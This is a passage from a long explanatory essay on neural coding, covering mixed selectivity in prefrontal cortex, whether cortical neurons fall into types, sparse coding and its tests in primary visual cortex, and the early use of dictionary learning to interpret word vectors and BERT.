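Reliable classification needed more than the 237 recorded neurons, so the researchers made extra ones from them by relabelling the objects. They assumed that if one neuron responds in some way to the flower, the brain has another that responds in the same way to the car. With these extra neurons, the estimated dimensionality came close to the maximum of 24. Relabelling a pure neuron only gives another pure neuron, so the procedure couldn't have produced this result from pure neurons alone. However, it can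 turn a few nonlinear neurons into many different ones, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption of symmetry between objects.

They also removed each neuron's average preference for one task over the other, and could still decode from the population which task the monkey was doing. For example, a neuron might fire at a rate of 10 for the flower and 0 for the car in the recall task, and the reverse in the recognition task. Its average rate is 5 in both tasks, but if you know the object from other neurons, you can work out the task from this neuron's firing rate.

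In the recall task, the monkeys made enough mistakes to analyse. On error trials the dimensionality of the neural activity collapsed, although the identity of the objects could still be decoded. The drop remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, and disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part. So the monkeys seem to have remembered the objects but lost the representation of how they were combined.

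*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice, which had to combine two cues by an exclusive-or rule to choose which way to turn. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, carried 86 per cent less information about the rewarded direction on error trials than on correct ones. The difference was smaller in the primary visual cortex. Both kinds of trial had the same cues and similar timing, so simple inattention is a less likely explanation. However, both studies are correlational, and a mistake at an earlier stage of processing could cause both the wrong choice and the loss of mixed activity.

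Mixed neurons also arise easily by accident. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated recurrent network of 1,000 units, in which 99.9 per cent of the units responded to a combination of the animal's choice and the phase of the task. Random connections followed by a threshold are enough to produce such responses, so their presence alone doesn't show that the brain needs them, and the error trials are better evidence that it does.

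### What mixing costs

A code that separates all inputs makes it hard to treat similar ones alike. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi studied this trade-off in 2013 using model neurons that received random mixtures of two sources of information. They varied the neurons' threshold, which changed the share of inputs each neuron responded to. Neurons that respond to many inputs help a readout distinguish similar inputs, while those that respond to fewer help it recognise noisy versions of inputs it has learned. The best share was around 10 per cent in all the realistic cases they examined.

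Fruit flies face the same problem with smell. According to *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, about 2,000 Kenyon cells represent odours in the part of the fly's brain that learns about them. The fly has to tell odours apart, but it also has to recognise the same odour in different encounters, and probably similar mixtures of chemicals. Some overlap between patterns helps with this recognition. The review suggests that a sparse but not extremely sparse code balances the two needs.

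Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Emin Orhan and Wei Ma analysed this in 2015 for neurons whose response to two objects is a blend of their responses to each. Suppose two neurons respond to quantities $x$ and $y$ as

$$r_1 = 0.6x + 0.4y, \qquad r_2 = 0.4x + 0.6y.$$

You can recover $x$ exactly as $3r_1 - 2r_2$. But if each neuron has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the estimate has noise of $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}$, or about 3.6. A pure neuron for $x$ would have given 1. Orhan and Ma found that such mixing usually hurts decoding more than even large increases in neural noise, and that the harm grows with the number of objects. It is smaller when neurons mix in different ways. If one neuron responds to the sum of $x$ and $y$ and the other to the difference, both scaled by $1/\sqrt{2}$, nothing is lost, because this only rotates the axes. (Shi, Li and colleagues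 (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that such a rotation can also make artificial units polysemantic.)

*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* reaches the opposite conclusion for conjunctive neurons, which in many cases led to far fewer decoding errors than pure neurons with the same number of spikes. Suppose an object has three features and the population fires 12 spikes. With pure neurons, each feature gets 4 spikes, so a change in one feature moves only 4 spikes from one neuron to another. With a dedicated neuron for each combination of features, the same change moves all 12, which is much harder to mistake for noise. However, three features with ten values each require 1,000 conjunctive neurons, compared with 30 pure ones.

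So the two analyses don't really conflict, since one concerns blends and the other conjunctions. Under the second analysis, the most thoroughly mixed neuron possible responds to a single combination of all the variables, so a population of such neurons is, oddly, a localist code for combinations.

### Keeping some structure

A population can avoid part of the trade-off if its mixing is only partly nonlinear. Suppose that, in the earlier example of colour, shape and conjunction cells, the conjunction cell fires at $\gamma$ instead of 1. We train a readout to tell blue from green using only squares, placing its boundary halfway between the two patterns, and then test it on diamonds.

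| Strength of the conjunction cell, $\gamma$ | Does the colour readout work for diamonds? | Noise in an exclusive-or readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no readout exists |
| 0.3 | yes | 6.8 |
| 2 | no | 1.7 |

The noise is expressed relative to that of one cell. With $\gamma = 2$, the colour readout depends mostly on the conjunction cell, which is silent for diamonds, so the readout misclassifies a blue diamond as green. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the colour readout also works for diamonds and the exclusive-or can still be read out, although a downstream neuron would need many such cells to average out the noise.

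Theorists call a variable abstract if a readout trained to decode it in some conditions also works in others. Silvia Bernardi, Fusi and colleagues looked for abstract variables in an experiment published in 2020. Monkeys learned which of two actions to make for each of four images, and whether the correct action would bring a reward. Both depended on which of two contexts was in force, and the context changed from time to time without any signal. In the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, several variables were abstract at once, including the hidden context. A linear classifier could also read out many of the other ways of dividing the conditions into two groups. *The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, which reports the experiment, describes this format as promoting both generalisation and flexibility.

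These monkeys already knew the task when the recordings began, but *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) followed two macaques from their first session on a new exclusive-or rule. The animals saw blue or green, then a square or a diamond. Blue then a square, or green then a diamond, led to a reward, and the other two pairs didn't. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but on unrewarded trials they increasingly looked away too soon, which showed that they were learning. Over about five weeks, the researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons and divided the sessions into four stages.

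At first, when the researchers plotted each neuron by its selectivity for colour, for shape and for their exclusive-or combination, they couldn't distinguish the resulting cloud of points from random scatter. A classifier could read out all three variables, as well as the irrelevant width of the shapes. By the last stage, colour, shape and width had become harder to read out, while the exclusive-or was as readable as before. The largest single dimension accounted for 58 per cent of the variance between conditions, up from 47. The neurons' selectivity had moved towards that of a model in which neurons respond only to the exclusive-or, which is also the solution that requires the fewest spikes.

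In a second experiment, pink and khaki took the roles of blue and green on some trials. Early on, neurons that distinguished blue from green did not distinguish pink from khaki in the same way. The correlation between the two preferences rose from −0.15 at that point to 0.37 by the last stage, and a readout trained on blue and green came to work on pink and khaki. It did so in the part of the trial before the shape appeared, when the monkey couldn't yet know whether a reward was coming, so reward expectation doesn't explain the result.

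The electrodes moved between sessions, so the researchers could measure changes in the population but couldn't track individual neurons. The study also covered only two monkeys learning one rule, which is a narrow basis for a general account. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the high dimensionality in earlier studies may come from how those animals were trained, for instance on tasks in which a variable matters in one block of trials but not the next. If so, random mixing is useful while an animal doesn't know which combinations of variables matter, or has to keep switching between them.

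Whether these neurons count as mixed also depends on which variables you choose. A neuron that responds only to the exclusive-or of colour and shape has nonlinear mixed selectivity for those two variables, but if the exclusive-or determines whether a reward is coming, the neuron has pure selectivity for reward. Likewise, a unit is localist only relative to a stated set of things.

### Do neurons fall into types?

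Even if every neuron responds to a mixture of variables, the neurons could still fall into a few types, each with its own way of combining them. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues therefore distinguish categorical from category-free mixed selectivity. Selectivity is categorical if neurons fall into distinct groups based on their responses, and category-free if the responses vary continuously.

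In 2014, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland found no sign that neurons in the rat posterior parietal cortex, which receives signals from several senses, fall into distinct types. They recorded from these neurons in rats trained to judge whether a series of flashes or clicks was fast or slow. Each neuron's response can be represented as an arrow whose direction depends on how strongly the neuron responds to each task variable. If neurons came in types, each arrow should have neighbours pointing in almost the same direction, but the neighbours were no closer than in a random population.

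In 2019, Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues found the reverse in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value. They trained rats to make decisions based on odours that were hard to tell apart and on the size of the reward. The neurons fell into groups, each of which responded to a single variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as how confident the rat should be. Neurons that sent their output to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, carried one such variable, the overall value of the choice. A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of odour and reward size may therefore be responding to a single variable that the experimenter hasn't thought of.

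*Functional Categories of Visuomotor Neurons in Macaque Frontal Eye Field* also reports types of neurons, in an area that controls eye movements. A clustering method recovered the traditional classes (visual neurons, movement neurons and neurons with both kinds of activity) and divided them further.

Clustering needs a careful comparison, though, because the usual algorithms return groups even when none exist. *Encoding of visual stimuli and behavioral goals in distinct anatomical areas* describes a common method: compress the responses, try up to ten groups, and keep the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group. This is sensible for mapping where similar neurons lie, which was the study's purpose. But the score is undefined for a single group, so it can't by itself show that the neurons don't form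 groups.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, added such a comparison and applied it across the mouse cortex. They used public recordings of about 14,000 neurons in 43 areas, from mice that turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. The image was more likely to appear on one side in some blocks of trials and on the other side in others. The analysis had four steps:

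1. Estimate how strongly each neuron responds to eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the type of block, the choice, the reward and the movement of the whiskers.
2. Group the neurons of one area by these eight numbers and compute the silhouette score.
3. Draw artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and the same correlations, and group them in the same way.
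4. Count the area as categorical only if the real score is significantly higher than the artificial ones.

Only three primary sensory areas passed the test, one each for vision, hearing and touch. Clustering became weaker from sensory to cognitive areas, with a rank correlation of −0.63. Pooling neurons from the prefrontal areas that had failed still produced no significant groups, but pooling neurons from the whole cortex did, because different areas respond to different things. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters, with clear regional patterns but mixed opinions close up.

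They also measured dimensionality over 16 conditions with the participation ratio, $(\sum \lambda)^2 / \sum \lambda^2$, where each $\lambda$ is the variance along one independent direction. This is the Treves-Rolls formula applied to variances and multiplied by the number of directions. Dimensionality rose along the hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.75, and was lowest where clustering was strongest. Clustering limits dimensionality because an area with $k$ groups of identical neurons behaves like one with $k$ neurons, so it can't have more than $k$ dimensions.

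"Always high-dimensional" was therefore a strange phrase for the preprint's title, and the version published in *Nature* in July 2026 replaced it with "highly separable". *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026) makes the revised claim that in every area, a linear readout can separate the conditions in as many ways as the information encoded there allows.

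The test supports a narrower claim than the one made by Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que la mayoría de las neuronas son generalistas* (2026) and the Zuckerman Institute, which both described most neurons as generalists. An area needed at least 50 usable neurons to be included, so in a localist code for the 16 conditions, some neurons would respond to the same condition and show up as clusters. The results are evidence against such a code. They provide little evidence about rare types, because a group as rare as the concept cells, which made up 6 per cent of one human sample, would amount to three neurons out of 50. The mice also had no task that required the variables Hirokawa's rats used, such as confidence. The model explained on average only 16 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activity, so most of what these neurons were doing remains unknown.

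### Neurons or populations

Fusi concludes from this work that the population, not the single neuron, is the proper unit of analysis. Neuroscientists sometimes call this view the population doctrine, in contrast to Barlow's neuron doctrine. Fusi told the Zuckerman Institute that for decades researchers studied one neuron at a time, "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". His colleague Liam Paninski adds in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that single electrodes tend to miss the quieter neurons, which respond to a range of stimuli. Churchland thinks a disordered cortex is also easier to build, because its connections don't have to reach precise targets.

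This is a good argument against naming a whole area after its most striking cells. But researchers who study single neurons have a strong counterargument that no part of the brain reads the population an experimenter records. According to the frontal eye field study, most pyramidal neurons, the main output cells of the cortex, project to no more than one other cortical area. Recordings from an area may look like a random mixture even if the area sends a single clean variable to each of its targets, as the orbitofrontal cortex apparently does to the striatum. The classifiers used to measure dimensionality can put a weight on any recorded neuron, including many that a real downstream neuron gets no input from.

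Some prefrontal neurons also respond to only one variable. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some neurons responded only to number, only to the order of the numbers or only to the decision, while others mixed these variables. The study suggests that strongly selective neurons could be important nodes in the network, while mixed ones widen the range of possible computations. *Neural population coding*, a 2015 review, acknowledges that high-dimensional mixing seems at odds with reports that small subpopulations can encode information effectively. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* suggests that both could exist, with dedicated circuits for computations that many tasks share and mixed neurons for the rest.

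Others regard the choice as a matter of description. *Spaces in the Brain* treats the two views as two ways of describing the same thing, because you can describe a neuron as a detector for its preferred stimulus or as one coordinate of a population's activity. Both descriptions fit the recordings, but they don't settle what happens when a neuron is lost or which cells affect a downstream neuron.

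Researchers could find out by recording many neurons, identifying the cell type and targets of each, and testing for groups again. If each target received its own kind of signal, the groups missing from the mouse data would appear. Hirokawa and colleagues did this for one pathway. Posani's team wants to compare function with molecular cell type, but according to The Transmitter, the tools to match such recordings to molecular profiles don't exist yet.

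## Why would visual cortex use a sparse code, and does it?

Theorists of mixed selectivity start from what downstream neurons need to read out, but theorists of vision started from the images that reach the eye and asked how a brain could describe them efficiently. Their best-known answer is sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Most tests of this idea concern the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

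### Redundant images

Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and an edge usually continues in the same direction, so you can predict much of an image from the rest of it. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the cortex recode their messages to reduce this redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the share of a channel's capacity that its messages don't use. The relays would save spikes by using few for common inputs and more for rare ones.

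Barlow's example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. B rarely fires without A. With invented frequencies, the code looks like this.

| Input | How often | Spikes in | Output | Spikes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 0 | neither | 0 |
| A only | 15% | 1 | X only | 1 |
| A and B | 14% | 2 | Y only | 1 |
| B only | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average number of spikes falls from 0.44 to 0.31, and you can still work out the input from the output. Y fires whenever B does, but X fires whenever A and B differ, which neither input fibre signals on its own. Barlow therefore predicted that using fewer spikes would produce neurons that respond to fairly complex features.

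He also speculated, "for entertainment only", that only one neuron might be active at any instant at the highest level. If a million such cells fired ten spikes a second in total, each would fire about once a day. He thought these ten spikes a second could describe everything we experience, since a skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with four words a second.

Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) decided he had been wrong about compression. The two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while V1 alone has around a billion neurons. V1's capacity is therefore probably much larger than that of the nerves, and since V1 can't create information, its redundancy must be larger too. The original idea could still have been right if V1 neurons fired at extremely low rates, but he found no convincing evidence that they do.

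He had also come to think that a compressed code would make learning harder. To learn what predicts food, an animal has to know how often things occur, but in a dense distributed code no unit is active only for the thing the animal needs to count. In his simplest model, counting $R$ things efficiently took about $R$ units, although $\log_2 R$ units are enough to tell them apart. For 1,000 things, that is about 1,000 units instead of 10. He concluded that the cortex should make hidden redundancy explicit rather than remove it.

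This is not quite an argument for localist coding. Overlap between patterns that the animal needs to distinguish makes the counting worse, but a sparse distributed code can keep that overlap small. A more complex model, with modifiable connections between its units, also needed fewer than $R$ units.

### The price of a spike

Spikes use a lot of energy because neurons have to pump ions back across their membranes afterwards. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin (2001) added up the energy used for signalling in rodents. They attributed 47 per cent of it to the spikes and 34 per cent to their effects on receiving neurons. They predicted that the brain would use distributed codes with at most 15 per cent of neurons active at once.

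Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled these figures up to the human cortex, where neurons are larger and a spike costs 3.3 times as much. He divided the energy available for spikes by their price:

1. Measurements of glucose use imply that the cortex consumes about $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per minute.
2. Resting neurons, their supporting cells and general upkeep take most of this, which leaves $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ for pumping back the ions that spikes let through.
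3. One spike needs $2.2 \times 10^9$ molecules for this, and the cortex has $1.9 \times 10^{10}$ neurons.
4. The average neuron can therefore afford about 9.3 spikes per minute, or 0.16 per second.

If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, only 1 neuron in 312 can send one at any time, even if all the others are silent. This estimate is uncertain. When Lennie changed several assumptions together so that each spike used less energy, the average rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for about 1 neuron in 53 to send a strong signal. The brain can also shift energy between regions, and he estimated that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 63 neurons are active in a strongly driven visual cortex.

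The energy argument seems sound, but energy limits only the total number of spikes. If the active neurons fire at 5 spikes per second instead of 50, the same amount of energy supports ten times as many of them. The argument also doesn't favour localist codes over sparse distributed ones, because a spike uses the same energy whether its neuron stands for one thing or takes part in a hundred patterns.

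A sparse code can also let a network store more memories. For one simple network with on-off connections, Rolls and Treves give a limit on the number of stored patterns that grows as $1/a^2$, where $a$ is the share of neurons active in each pattern. Reducing this share from 10 to 1 per cent raises the limit from around 100 patterns to around 10,000.

### Learning a dictionary

None of these arguments predicts what a particular neuron in V1 should respond to. Physiologists had known since the work of Hubel and Wiesel that its "simple cells" respond to bars and edges at one place, in one orientation and on one spatial scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that a program could learn filters of this kind from photographs. They assumed that an image $I$ is a weighted sum of dictionary elements $\phi_i$, each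 of which is itself a small image:

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\, \phi_i(x,y).$$

The coefficients $a_i$ change from image to image and correspond to the activity of the neurons. The program looks for coefficients and elements that minimise

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i \phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, with weight $\lambda$. Olshausen and Field tried $|a|$, $\log(1+a^2)$ and $-e^{-a^2}$ for $S$ and got similar results with each. All three penalize a few large coefficients less than many moderate ones.

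Learning alternates between finding the coefficients and improving the dictionary:

1. Start with random elements and take a patch of a photograph.
2. Keep the elements fixed and move each coefficient downhill on $E$, at a rate proportional to $b_i - \sum_j C_{ij} a_j - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} S'(a_i)$, until the coefficients settle. Here $b_i$ is how well element $i$ matches the patch, and $C_{ij}$ is how much elements $i$ and $j$ overlap.
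3. After 100 patches, change each element by a small multiple of the average of $a_i$ times the remaining error. Elements that were active when the reconstruction went wrong thus move towards what was missing.
4. Rescale the elements so that all coefficients keep the same variance, then repeat.

The rescaling prevents a trick. Doubling every element and halving every coefficient would leave the reconstruction unchanged but lower the penalty.

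A dictionary of three elements for two-pixel images shows what the second step does. The elements are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and $S(a) = |a|$. If $\lambda$ is very small, the reconstruction is almost exact, and the program picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values.

| Input | Coefficients of the three elements | Their sum | Sum without the third element |
|---|---|---|---|
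| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5, 0, 0.71 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

You can build the input (1, 1) from the first two elements with coefficients that sum to 2, or from the third alone with a coefficient of about 1.41, so the penalty selects the third. The first element matches all three inputs equally well, with $b_1 = 1$ each time, but its coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0. For the input (1, 1), the first element's overlap with the third (0.71) times the third's coefficient (1.41) gives an inhibition of 1, which exactly cancels the first element's drive.

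This competition is called explaining away: once one element accounts for the input, the others have nothing left to account for. A neuron that follows this rule responds differently to the same first pixel depending on the second, so it isn't a simple filter. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) proposed that this competition explains the mild nonlinearity of real simple cells. Explaining away matters most when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than the input has dimensions, as in this example.

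In the original experiment, Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. After training on about 400,000 patches, most of the 192 elements had become small oriented stripes at particular places and scales. On average, they covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and 2 times as long for simple cells.

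The resulting code is distributed for images, because describing a patch usually takes several elements and each element helps describe many patches. It could still be localist for particular kinds of edges, though several overlapping elements can also represent one kind of edge together.

### What the resemblance proves

This result was impressive because the program was given no information about neurons. Not every method of summarising images would have produced it. Principal components analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions in which images vary most, produces patterns that extend over the whole patch, and most of them look nothing like the receptive fields of cortical neurons.

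But the resemblance is fairly weak evidence that V1 minimises this particular function, because other objectives can produce similar filters. Olshausen and Field wrote that the result "should not come as a surprise", since natural images contain localised, oriented structure, and they listed several other learning algorithms that seemed capable of reaching similar results. One family of methods finds edge filters by looking for statistically independent components instead of imposing a sparsity penalty on a reconstruction. Artificial networks trained only to classify photographs also typically develop oriented filters in their first layer.

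The match was also less complete than it first seemed. According to *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, a 2019 review, critics complained that early models produced stereotyped edge detectors and missed the variety of receptive fields in cats and monkeys. Rehn and Sommer obtained that variety by limiting the number of active units instead of their average activity. Their change improves the theory, but they chose it to fit receptive fields that physiologists had already measured. A stronger test is whether neurons in V1 fire sparsely.

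### Sparse firing in monkeys

For *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), Vinje and Gallant recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They made films that imitated what reaches a neuron's receptive field as a monkey looks around a natural scene. In some films the picture covered only the receptive field, and in others it was up to four times as wide. The area around a receptive field doesn't make the neuron fire by itself, but it can change the neuron's response, as explaining away would predict.

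They measured each neuron's selectivity on a reversed version of $a$, where higher values mean a more selective neuron. Average selectivity rose from 41 per cent for the smallest pictures to 62 per cent for the largest, so $a$ fell from about 0.59 to 0.38. When the surroundings changed a response, they suppressed it about 4.5 times as often as they increased it. Different neurons' responses also became less alike. If you treat each neuron's responses to the film as a vector, the average angle between two neurons' vectors grew from 51 to 67 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap.

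All this fits the theory well, but one control weakens the conclusion that the code is matched to natural scenes. In 22 neurons, random sequences of striped patterns produced about the same selectivity as the natural films. The surroundings may therefore make V1 neurons more selective for almost any picture with oriented structure.

Vinje and Gallant recorded these neurons one at a time with electrodes, so they had to infer how many are active together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues measured that number directly in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018). They gave neurons in two awake macaques a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, then filmed 1,225 neurons in one animal and 982 in the other through a window in the skull. Each monkey saw 2,250 natural images three times. Tang and colleagues called a response strong if it exceeded half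 of the neuron's highest response. On average, an image evoked strong responses in 6.0 of the 1,225 neurons and 4.1 of the 982, or slightly under 0.5 per cent.

The average neuron in the first monkey responded strongly to 11 of the 2,250 images, which is also 0.49 per cent. Average sparseness and average selectivity have to be equal in any table of responses, although Tang and colleagues treat their agreement as a finding.

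The figure of 0.5 per cent also looks more extreme than it is. Suppose a neuron's responses to 2,250 images follow an exponential distribution, with many weak responses and progressively fewer strong ones. It scores 50 per cent on Vinje and Gallant's scale, less than their average neuron did with large pictures. But only about 1.6 per cent of its responses will exceed half its highest response, which will be about 8.3 times its mean. Tang's neurons were around three times as selective by this measure, so the difference is much smaller than it appears from the two headline figures.

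The researchers also tested how much the strong responses matter by training a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen.

| Responses the decoder could use | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 38% |
| Only the strongest 0.5% | 28% | 21% |
| Guessing | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Half of the achievable accuracy is a lot to get from so few responses, but the decoder needed the strongest 30 to 40 per cent of responses to get within a hundredth of its full accuracy, so the weaker ones also carry information. Tang and colleagues compare their cells to "grandmother neurons", but allow that the code may be an extremely sparse population code. The second description fits better, because one of the cells they illustrate preferred a curve, such as the lower rim of a cat's eye, that can appear in pictures of many different things.

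### Sparse, or optimised to be sparse?

Selective neurons produce sparse activity whether or not the brain is minimising activity. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), argued that the absolute level of sparseness therefore can't show that V1 minimises activity, and looked at changes in sparseness instead. They derived two predictions from a model like Olshausen and Field's. Sparseness should increase as a young animal learns what the world looks like, and decrease under anaesthesia, which disrupts the connections within the cortex that would carry out explaining away but leaves the input from the eyes mostly intact.

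Researchers recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets while the animals watched films, at ages from eye opening (about 29 days) to adulthood (151 days). Sparseness fell with age, with a rank correlation of −0.75 for population sparseness. In three rats, sparseness rose as the anaesthetic became stronger. Both results are the opposite of what sparse coding predicts.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that the first prediction doesn't follow from the theory. In their model, each neuron adjusts its threshold to keep its average firing rate near a target. The model's activity became less sparse as it learned oriented filters if it started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, but sparser if it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Both versions ended up with similar filters and similar sparseness.

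The same thing happened in Olshausen and Field's original program. If the dictionary elements start out faint, reconstructing an image requires large coefficients. The penalty suppresses many of those coefficients, so the code starts very sparse and becomes less sparse as the elements grow.

This is a good reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because development can now go either way. It also can't explain the effect of anaesthesia, since that concerned adult animals. Berkes and colleagues also found that effect with a measure that doesn't change when the same amount is subtracted from every firing rate. This matters because anaesthesia lowers firing rates overall, and such a subtraction makes a neuron look more selective on the Treves-Rolls formula. The result rests on only 39 recorded units, each of which may combine several neurons, but it is probably the best evidence against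 the idea that the waking cortex works to make its activity as sparse as possible.

*Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (2020) reports sparse responses in mouse V1, but the mice were anaesthetised, which may have made the activity sparser.

### A thousand dimensions

In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues published recordings of about 10,000 neurons at once in mouse V1. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026), which reanalyses the data, describes their method. The mice saw each of 2,800 natural images at least twice. Stringer's team looked for directions of population activity along which the responses to the first showing matched the responses to the second. Activity unrelated to the image differs between showings, so on average it doesn't contribute to the match.

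They found on the order of 1,000 dimensions related to the images. The variance along them followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the tenth dimension had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth. The first ten of 1,000 dimensions would then account for 39 per cent of the total variance, compared with 1 per cent in a code that had removed all redundancy and used every dimension equally.

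(The participation ratio, which Posani's team used for the mouse cortex, would be only about 34 for this power law. Whether V1 counts as high-dimensional therefore depends partly on the measure. It also depends on the images, because 32 images gave only about 30 dimensions.)

*The fractal brain* interprets the power law as a compromise between an efficient code without redundancy and a robust, partly redundant one. This fits Barlow's later view better than his earlier one. The law also doesn't seem to depend on the spatial statistics of the images, which is a difficulty for a theory that derives the code from those statistics. But the mice had seen the world for weeks before the experiment, so new test images would not necessarily have changed a code they had already learned.

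A high-dimensional code can be sparse or dense. A localist code for 1,000 things has about 1,000 dimensions, and a dense code made of random patterns can have as many. The 2019 review nevertheless cites several studies in mice and monkeys as suggesting that V1 responses are neither sparse nor low-dimensional, so the recording results so far conflict even on whether V1 is sparse.

The power law itself has held up in other species. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to 1 in macaques, though with only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports a similar pattern across many dimensions in humans, but it used brain scans, which can't show how sparsely single neurons fire.

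Part of the disagreement about sparseness may come from treating all V1 neurons as alike. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (November 2026) describes recordings from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area, while macaques looked at naturalistic images. The neurons ranged continuously from very selective to hardly selective. Some coded in both directions, with one feature raising their firing and another lowering it.

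The coefficients in Olshausen and Field's model can be negative, but a firing rate can't, so a sparse code needs either two neurons per element or one neuron that fires enough at baseline to signal negative values by firing less, which a mostly silent neuron can't do. But a baseline of 10 spikes per second is about 60 times the average rate that Lennie thought a human neuron's energy supply could sustain.

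## How did sparse coding become a tool for reading artificial networks?

Olshausen and Field's method works on any lists of numbers, including the activity in one layer of an artificial network. In the 2010s researchers began to apply sparse coding to the numbers that language software uses to represent words, and by 2024 they had applied it to a commercial chatbot. They now use the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activity as a few entries from a large dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as built directly on decades of work on sparse coding. The mathematics stayed mostly the same, but researchers began to make a much stronger claim about the dictionary.

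### Word senses inside word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program learns for a word from the other words that tend to occur near it. "Tie" has only one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had:

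$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{match}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{fasten}}.$$

Their theory predicts that each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that meaning. To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word with a new, artificially ambiguous word, and trained a vector for it. With ten pairs, the cosine between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. It stayed above 0.7 even when the new words had replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

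Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same sum, so the equation alone isn't enough to find a word's meanings. Arora and colleagues therefore learned one dictionary of about 2,000 elements for all words and let each word use at most five. Words have to share elements, so the clothing sense of "tie" ended up with the same element as "trousers" and "blouse". The five elements for "spring" lay near "months", "brakes", "flower", "creek" and "humid". A word's fifth element was often a mistake, and the one for "tie" concerned opera singers. When the program had to pick a word's real meanings out of 20 candidates, 65 per cent of its picks were right and it found 75 per cent of the real meanings. Graduate students who weren't native speakers did about as well.

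### From word vectors to a deployed model

A word vector of this kind is the same in every sentence. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, a word's vector changes from layer to layer as the network takes in the context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Bruno Olshausen, learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of an early transformer called BERT. At the input, one element responded equally to "left" as a form of the verb "leave" and to other uses of the word, but by layer 4 its activity alone nearly separated them. Another came to respond to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest responses in layer 6 were to such measurements, compared with 95.5 per cent in layer 10.

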